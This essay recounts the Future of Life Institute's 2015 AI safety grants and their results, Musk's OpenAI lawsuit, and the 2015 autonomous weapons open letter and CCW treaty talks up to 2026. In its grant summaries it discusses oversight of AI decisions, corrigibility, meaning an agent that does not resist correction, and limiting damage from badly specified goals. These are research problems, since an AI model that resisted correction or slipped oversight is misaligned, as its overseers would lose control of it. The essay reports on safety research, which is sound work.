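Owain Evans of Oxford proposed models that allow for procrastination, impulsiveness and bad planning, according to the project summaries in the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*. One difficulty is that the same behaviour can fit several explanations. A person who eats cake every day may love cake or have little self-control. Evans therefore planned to compare the system's conclusions about people's preferences with their own judgements. This seems sensible, although people can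 also misjudge their own preferences.

Russell's team, at Berkeley, had a similar concern. A system shouldn't infer from people's failure to cure cancer that they don't care about it. The Future of Life Institute's *2016 Annual Report* lists a well-known paper under his grant, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. They described a game in which a person and a robot share the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. The robot does better if it learns about the goal before doing anything drastic, and the person does better by teaching it. The list matches papers to grant recipients, so it doesn't show how much of the work the grant paid for.

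### Oversight without a person present

Paul Christiano, also at Berkeley, received $50,000 to study a compromise between two ways of running an AI system. A person could approve every decision, which is safe but becomes slow and expensive as the system gets more capable. Alternatively, the system could pursue a goal on its own, which is dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano suggested that the system do what a human operator would have decided if asked.

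He named two problems with this. The system might predict the operator wrongly, and some decisions might be too complicated for the operator to judge without help. Consulting a real operator on a random sample of decisions could catch some of the wrong predictions. It would not solve the problem of complicated decisions, since the operator's answer might be wrong too.

### Unknown unknowns

Dietterich's project, for $200,000, was about situations that a system's designers never thought of. A standard system chooses the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

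EU(a) = Σ P(s) × U(a, s)

Here *s* is a possible situation, P(s) is its probability, and U(a, s) measures how good the result would be. The sum includes only situations that the designers put into the model. If a car's software has categories only for pedestrians, cyclists and other cars, it may classify a kangaroo as one of these with high confidence.

Dietterich wanted the system to detect when something doesn't resemble its past experience, and then to act cautiously or ask a person for help. It would first rule out unsafe actions and then maximise utility. A paper on FLI's list, by Dietterich and three colleagues, dealt with how many examples a program needs to recognise unusual ones. Percy Liang of Stanford worked on related questions with a grant of $255,160. In one method from his group, a program answers only when every model that fits its training data gives the same answer.

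### Theory for much more capable systems

Benja Fallenstein of MIRI received $250,000 to study superintelligence with simplified mathematical models. In her proposal, she compared this to the work of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who derived the rocket equation in 1903, long before anyone could build a rocket that reached space. Part of the aim was to develop a better model of a corrigible agent, meaning one that doesn't resist correction.

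FLI lists several MIRI papers under this grant. In one of them, Jessica Taylor proposed that a system should not always choose the action with the highest score, because a badly written goal does the most damage when actions are extreme. The system could instead consider actions that people might ordinarily take and pick one at random from, for example, the best-scoring 10%. If ordinary actions cause a disaster with probability *p*, each choice made this way causes one with probability at most 10*p*. This guarantee is useful when *p* is tiny, but the risk adds up if the system makes millions of choices.

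Another paper, by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gave a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. FLI expected this to help a program assess a more advanced successor, where Gödel's theorem is an obstacle to a full proof. Ramana Kumar of Cambridge received $36,750 to turn partial solutions to the same problem into working code.

Bas Steunebrink, at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, thought this was the wrong approach. He argued in his summary that proofs about self-improving machines depend on unrealistic assumptions and end up "not proving much at all". He proposed that a machine should instead make small, reversible changes to itself and keep those that experience supports. FLI gave him $196,650, funding both sides of the disagreement. It also gave Selman $24,950 to study how quickly AI could progress beyond human level. He would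 use complexity theory, on which he had based his doubts about an intelligence explosion.

### Results after 18 months

A year and a half into the projects, Open Philanthropy published an assessment repeating FLI's count of 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees had organised or attended. But according to FLI's 2016 report, the grants had funded only 15 workshops. That report's publication list also includes a working paper and a technical report.

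Open Philanthropy thought four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. It might have funded another nine itself, and it doubted that those would have happened without the competition. It was less enthusiastic about six policy and strategy projects, which it probably would not have supported. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism community who, it thought, would quite likely have done similar work anyway, and two went to CFAR and its summer programme for gifted high school students. Open Philanthropy gave no verdict on at least eight other grants, and on more if these groups overlap.

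Roughly eight of the 37 projects had been below the cut-off when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. It thought most of these were probably funded because of its contribution, though FLI might have funded some anyway by cutting other grants. Six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. Eight grants of average size would total almost exactly what Open Philanthropy gave, so the estimate of eight is plausible.

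The staff who made these judgements had low confidence in them and were partly assessing their own work. Daniel Dewey had helped FLI run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy. Still, Open Philanthropy admitted that its own effect on the field's growth was probably small, because the competition would have gone ahead anyway. Lempel thought the results were worth the money but was less sure that they were worth his time.

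Open Philanthropy had also become more worried that researchers might describe work they already planned to do as safety research, though it named no examples. Whether research has been relabeled this way can be hard to judge. For example, one paper on FLI's list, by Aijun Bai and Russell, presents a way for programs to look further ahead when they plan, which makes them more capable. But the paper also fits Russell's proposal, because his project was partly about how machines should make decisions in limited time.

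### Criticisms of the competition

Open Philanthropy liked the outcome but thought FLI had rushed. Some applicants could not tell which topics were eligible, and others did not know whether to negotiate the overhead limit with their universities. FLI's estimate of the number of excellent first-round proposals was also higher than Open Philanthropy's own reading supported. Open Philanthropy attributed this to FLI asking for money and giving advice at the same time.

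The budgets were a more serious problem. FLI told finalists that proposals for less than $100,000 had a better chance, although $100,000 was roughly the minimum in the original call. Ten of the 32 project grants were below that. Katja Grace's $49,310, for example, paid mainly for a part-time researcher for a year (Grace 2015, *New funding for AI Impacts*). Many of the three-year projects had about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost.

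Several applicants considered withdrawing because the full proposal was so much work for so little money, and some strong teams from leading institutions withdrew between the rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that these withdrawals were one reason the winners did little work on deep learning, the branch of AI based on neural networks. There were exceptions: Fuxin Li had $121,642 to study when a deep network's answer is likely to be wrong, and Kaj Sotala planned some experiments with his $20,000. In hindsight, the shortage of deep learning work was probably the biggest gap in the programme, because later AI systems relied heavily on these methods.

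Open Philanthropy also considered it risky for volunteers to run a programme of this size, and noted that FLI had no public relations professional despite the press attention. But volunteers kept costs low, and FLI spent most of its $2.9 million in 2015 on the first instalments of the grants.

### The other $4 million

FLI had planned to spend the rest of Musk's gift on whatever areas turned out to be most promising. In July 2018 it announced a second round of grants, worth $2 million, for ten projects (Conn 2018, *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*). This round focused more narrowly on AI with general abilities. The largest grants, of $276,000 each, went to Allan Dafoe for research on AI governance and to Marcus Hutter for mathematical work on controlling AI. Evans and Stefano Ermon received funding for a second time. The two rounds account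 for about $8 million of the $10 million, and it is unclear what happened to the rest.

The first round averaged a little over $2 million a year for three years, about as much as the combined annual budgets of MIRI and FHI. That was a lot for the field in 2015, but it would have been a modest programme a decade later. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy offered about $40 million in a single call for technical AI safety research, six times FLI's entire first round.

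### Musk and OpenAI

Musk soon gave more to OpenAI, a nonprofit laboratory that he, Sam Altman and others founded in December 2015 to build advanced AI. He donated at least $38 million, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026), and left in 2018 after a power struggle with Altman. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, accusing it of betraying its founding mission.

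At the April 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, Musk testified about a 2015 meeting with Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. Page had predicted that AI would bring utopia. When Musk worried that Page wasn't taking the risks seriously, Page called him a "specieist", meaning someone who prefers humans to digital forms of life. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of this remark. OpenAI's lawyer replied that Musk was suing out of "sour grapes" and now had his own AI company, xAI. The jury rejected Musk's claims in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). In June, a judge dismissed xAI's separate trade secrets suit against OpenAI (Stempel, 2026, *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*).

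Musk was explaining his motives 11 years later, as the plaintiff in a lawsuit, so his story about Page calls for some caution. He had also been warning about AI since 2014, before the meeting he described. In Roytburg's account, neither Musk in his testimony nor OpenAI's lawyer in reply mentioned FLI, and there is no good evidence that the conference or the grants led Musk to found OpenAI.

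## The open letter on autonomous weapons

Four weeks after announcing its grants, FLI published another open letter, which asked for a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. The idea came from Stuart Russell, who had spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty. Russell (2022) traces his involvement to February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed to ask for his support against "killer robots". He replied that computer scientists could start with a professional code of conduct that forbade designing algorithms that can decide to kill people.

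In April 2015 Russell spoke in Geneva to member governments of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm soldiers and civilians indiscriminately. Many arms control experts thought autonomous weapons were 20 to 30 years away, but Russell's robotics colleagues said "18 months, tops". He doubted that moral arguments would sway the major powers, so he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish could carry three grams of explosive, enough to kill someone at close range, and that a shipping container could hold a million of them. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not. Russell and his allies concluded that presentations alone would not be enough.

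Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, presented the letter with Russell on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. Walsh also dealt with the press. FLI hosted the letter and checked the signatures, and Tegmark was the contact. Richard Mallah collected more signatures at a conference in Berlin. Heather Roff, who had just won an FLI grant and had addressed the April meeting in Geneva, signed the letter, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015). It is unclear whether she helped write it.

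### What the signatories wanted to ban

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and engage targets without human intervention". An example is an armed quadcopter that searches for people who meet certain criteria and kills them. The definition excludes cruise missiles, as well as remotely piloted drones if people make all the targeting decisions. Russell compares this autonomy to that of a chess program, whose programmers write it and press "start" but don't choose its moves.

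Governments have since settled on similar wording. The draft *Rolling text* (2025) from the GGE on LAWS, the group of government experts that meets under the CCW, covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention.

The signatories' argument goes roughly like this:

1. Armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, not decades.
2. If any major military power goes ahead, a global arms race is virtually inevitable.
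3. The weapons need no costly or rare materials, so every significant power will mass-produce them, and they will eventually reach terrorists, dictators and warlords through the black market.
4. They are ideal for assassinations, for subduing a population and for killing members of one ethnic group.
5. Governments should therefore prevent the arms race by banning "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control".

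Even if the first four points were all true, a ban could still be a bad idea because it might not work. As evidence that it could, the signatories cited the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, which chemists and biologists had broadly supported, and the bans on blinding lasers and on nuclear weapons in space, which most physicists had supported. They also wanted to keep weapons from tarnishing their field and turning the public against AI.

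Blinding lasers are the closest precedent, because governments banned them in 1995, under the CCW itself, before armies had used them. But an army that gives up blinding lasers loses one narrow type of weapon, whereas autonomy could improve almost any drone, tank or submarine. Russell prefers the comparison with biological weapons. President Nixon renounced them in 1969 after becoming convinced that they would reduce American security, because poorer countries could also make them cheaply. This argument is more likely to persuade a major power, though it assumes that autonomous weapons would help weak countries more than strong ones.

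### Who signed

People kept signing, so the published totals differ. On 29 July, Tegmark (2015) reported signatures from over 1,700 AI and robotics researchers and over 11,000 others in *Open letter on AI weapons*. By mid-August, Walsh reported more than 2,700 researchers in The Conversation's *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly*. A later FLI count, reprinted by Stop Killer Robots (2015), listed 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others. At the end of December, Conn reported over 3,000 researchers and over 17,000 others. In 2022, Russell reported 4,667 researchers and nearly 27,000 others.

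The researchers who signed included Demis Hassabis and 21 of his colleagues at DeepMind, Yann LeCun of Facebook, Eric Horvitz and six past presidents of AAAI. Oren Etzioni, who had complained about one-sided coverage of AI's risks, signed too. People could worry about armed quadcopters without believing in superintelligence. But signing this letter committed them to more than signing the January one, because it asked governments to give up a weapon, while the January letter asked only for research.

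### Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a standard from arms control talks that requires a person to really decide on each use of force. The letter doesn't define it, and it is hard to say when a person has really decided. Suppose a computer proposes 100 targets an hour to one officer, who has to approve each of them. The officer makes every decision, but with 36 seconds for each target may do little more than trust the machine.

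Governments still disagree about how much human control is enough. At an informal meeting before the 2026 sessions, one delegation wanted to prohibit any system that doesn't allow for meaningful human control, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Turkey's delegate took a much looser view, saying in a UN transcript that the experts' references to control set no new legal standard and don't require constant, direct control of a weapon.

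The experts' final report, adopted in September 2026, says commanders should set advance limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. A drone that may attack only tanks, in one valley, for one hour could plausibly meet these conditions even though nobody picks the individual tanks, but it would fail the stricter standard.

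### The exchange with the critics

Evan Ackerman, the robotics editor of the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, published an article against the ban within days. He had already opposed a ban in *Human Rights Watch is Apparently Terrified of Military Robots*, when Human Rights Watch proposed one. Russell, Tegmark and Walsh replied to the new article in the same magazine.

Ackerman argued, among other things, that a ban can't be enforced. As Vice's *Or Maybe We Shouldn’t Ban Killer Robots* summarises it, no ban would mean anything to the people who want to build such weapons. Galliott (2015), a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign against the weapons, also considered UN bans virtually useless. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them*, he called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". In October Sam Wallace, a former US army officer, called the proposal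 "unrealistic and dangerous". Russell, Tegmark and Walsh answered him as well, and Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, thanked him for arguing in the open.

The signatories reply that the bans on chemical and biological weapons have worked. Russell thinks this is partly because of their moral simplicity, since a total ban keeps the stigma on a weapon. But the letter's third point, that autonomous weapons are cheap and need no special materials, supports the critics, because a treaty would then be hard to enforce against a small group with a workshop. It could do more about mass production by armies and arms companies, which was the signatories' main concern. Even then, inspectors might struggle to tell a piloted drone from an autonomous one if the only difference is the software.

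Another objection was that the letter covered only "offensive" weapons. The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* points out that defensive ones are apparently acceptable, a departure from the position of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. This is a weakness in the letter, because the same quadcopter can guard a base or attack a village. Russell uses a clearer test in a later essay, where he doesn't count missile defence as lethal because it targets missiles rather than people.

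In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house, where they discussed a narrower ban, covering only weapons below a certain weight and explosive payload. The precedent was an 1868 declaration against exploding projectiles under 400 grams. Such a ban would prevent swarms of tiny killing machines but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines and aircraft. Russell thought this better than nothing, but he worried that it would normalize letting machines decide whom to kill.

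The most serious objection to a ban was that armed robots might kill fewer civilians than human soldiers do. Ackerman thought the real question was whether armed robots could do better than armed people, according to Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat*. Ron Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, joined the debate in IEEE Spectrum in August. In an extract published by Georgia Tech (2015), he called an outright ban premature because such systems might reduce civilian deaths. One of his reasons was that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure about a target.

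Some supporters of a ban doubted that software could tell civilians from combatants, a concern that Scientific American's *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* repeats. Russell thinks that arguments about accuracy on either side distract from how far autonomous weapons will change warfare and the balance of power. He replies that Arkin's side assumes armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones now. If the new weapons halved civilian deaths per attack but were so cheap that there were three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half.

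Nobody knows the real numbers. Arkin's argument is strongest for a disciplined army that would have fought the same battles without autonomous weapons, while Russell's applies best to anyone else who might obtain them.

### The forecasts and recent wars

The signatories were right that the technology was close. In 2017 Russell showed *Slaughterbots*, an FLI-funded short film about swarms of tiny killer drones, to diplomats in Geneva. The Russian ambassador objected that such weapons couldn't exist for another 25 or 30 years. Earlier that year a Turkish manufacturer had revealed the Kargu, a drone whose current version is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive.

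It is harder to establish how far armies have used autonomous weapons. Russell cites a 2021 UN report that Kargu drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya in 2020, which he takes to be autonomous use. But ICTJ's *UN and Red Cross Step Up Call for International Rules* (2026) noted that neither organization had confirmed any battlefield use when they appealed for new rules in August 2026. The Red Cross's *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons* nevertheless describes the weapons as "already a reality". According to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), activists say drones have struck targets independently in a few cases, but there has been no widespread rollout.

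Most of the killing has involved drones that a person still controls. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) reports that semi-autonomous drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, and that drones of all kinds caused 80% of civilian deaths in Sudan this year, by the UN's count. These wars support the signatories' view that cheap flying weapons would spread quickly. But the proposed ban would have allowed many of these drones, because people choose their targets.

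There is less evidence for the letter's worst predictions. Anna Hehir of FLI told NPR that criminals and other non-state groups can easily buy or build some autonomous weapons. But she works for the organisation that published the letter, and easy access to these weapons doesn't show that anyone has used them for ethnic killing. Nobody has yet confirmed a massacre by autonomous weapons.

### The treaty talks

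Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the CCW in 2014, before the letter, and the letter did not lead to a treaty. The CCW's 128 member countries decide by consensus, so in practice each has a veto. In 2023 they asked the group of experts only to draft "elements" of a possible agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding.

On 29 October 2026 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call for negotiations under the CCW. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

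The CCW's Review Conference, held every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November. Russia held up the first day by objecting to the agenda. The table shows the main proposals and the outcome, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A protocol is a binding addition to the treaty.

| | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
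| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Compromise proposal | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | Document of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority backed a protocol by 2028, but the wording became weaker overnight. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still required the experts to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold blames Russia above all. He works for a group that campaigns for a treaty, and the official record doesn't name the countries that objected, but his account fits the American proposal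 and the October vote.

Tegmark complained that governments had agreed "to just talk about the issue". This is a little harsh, since the experts now have to write the agreement, starting in March 2027, and recommend whether to make it binding. But they too must work by consensus, so in 2028 any country that opposes a binding treaty can block a recommendation for one.

Supporters could instead take the treaty to the General Assembly, which doesn't need unanimity. Russell expected this in 2022. He pointed out that the Assembly had adopted the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996 after a body that works by consensus failed to agree on it. But a treaty binds only the countries that join it. The letter's signatories feared in 2015 that a major military power would start an arms race, and the United States, Russia and China would probably stay out of the treaty.
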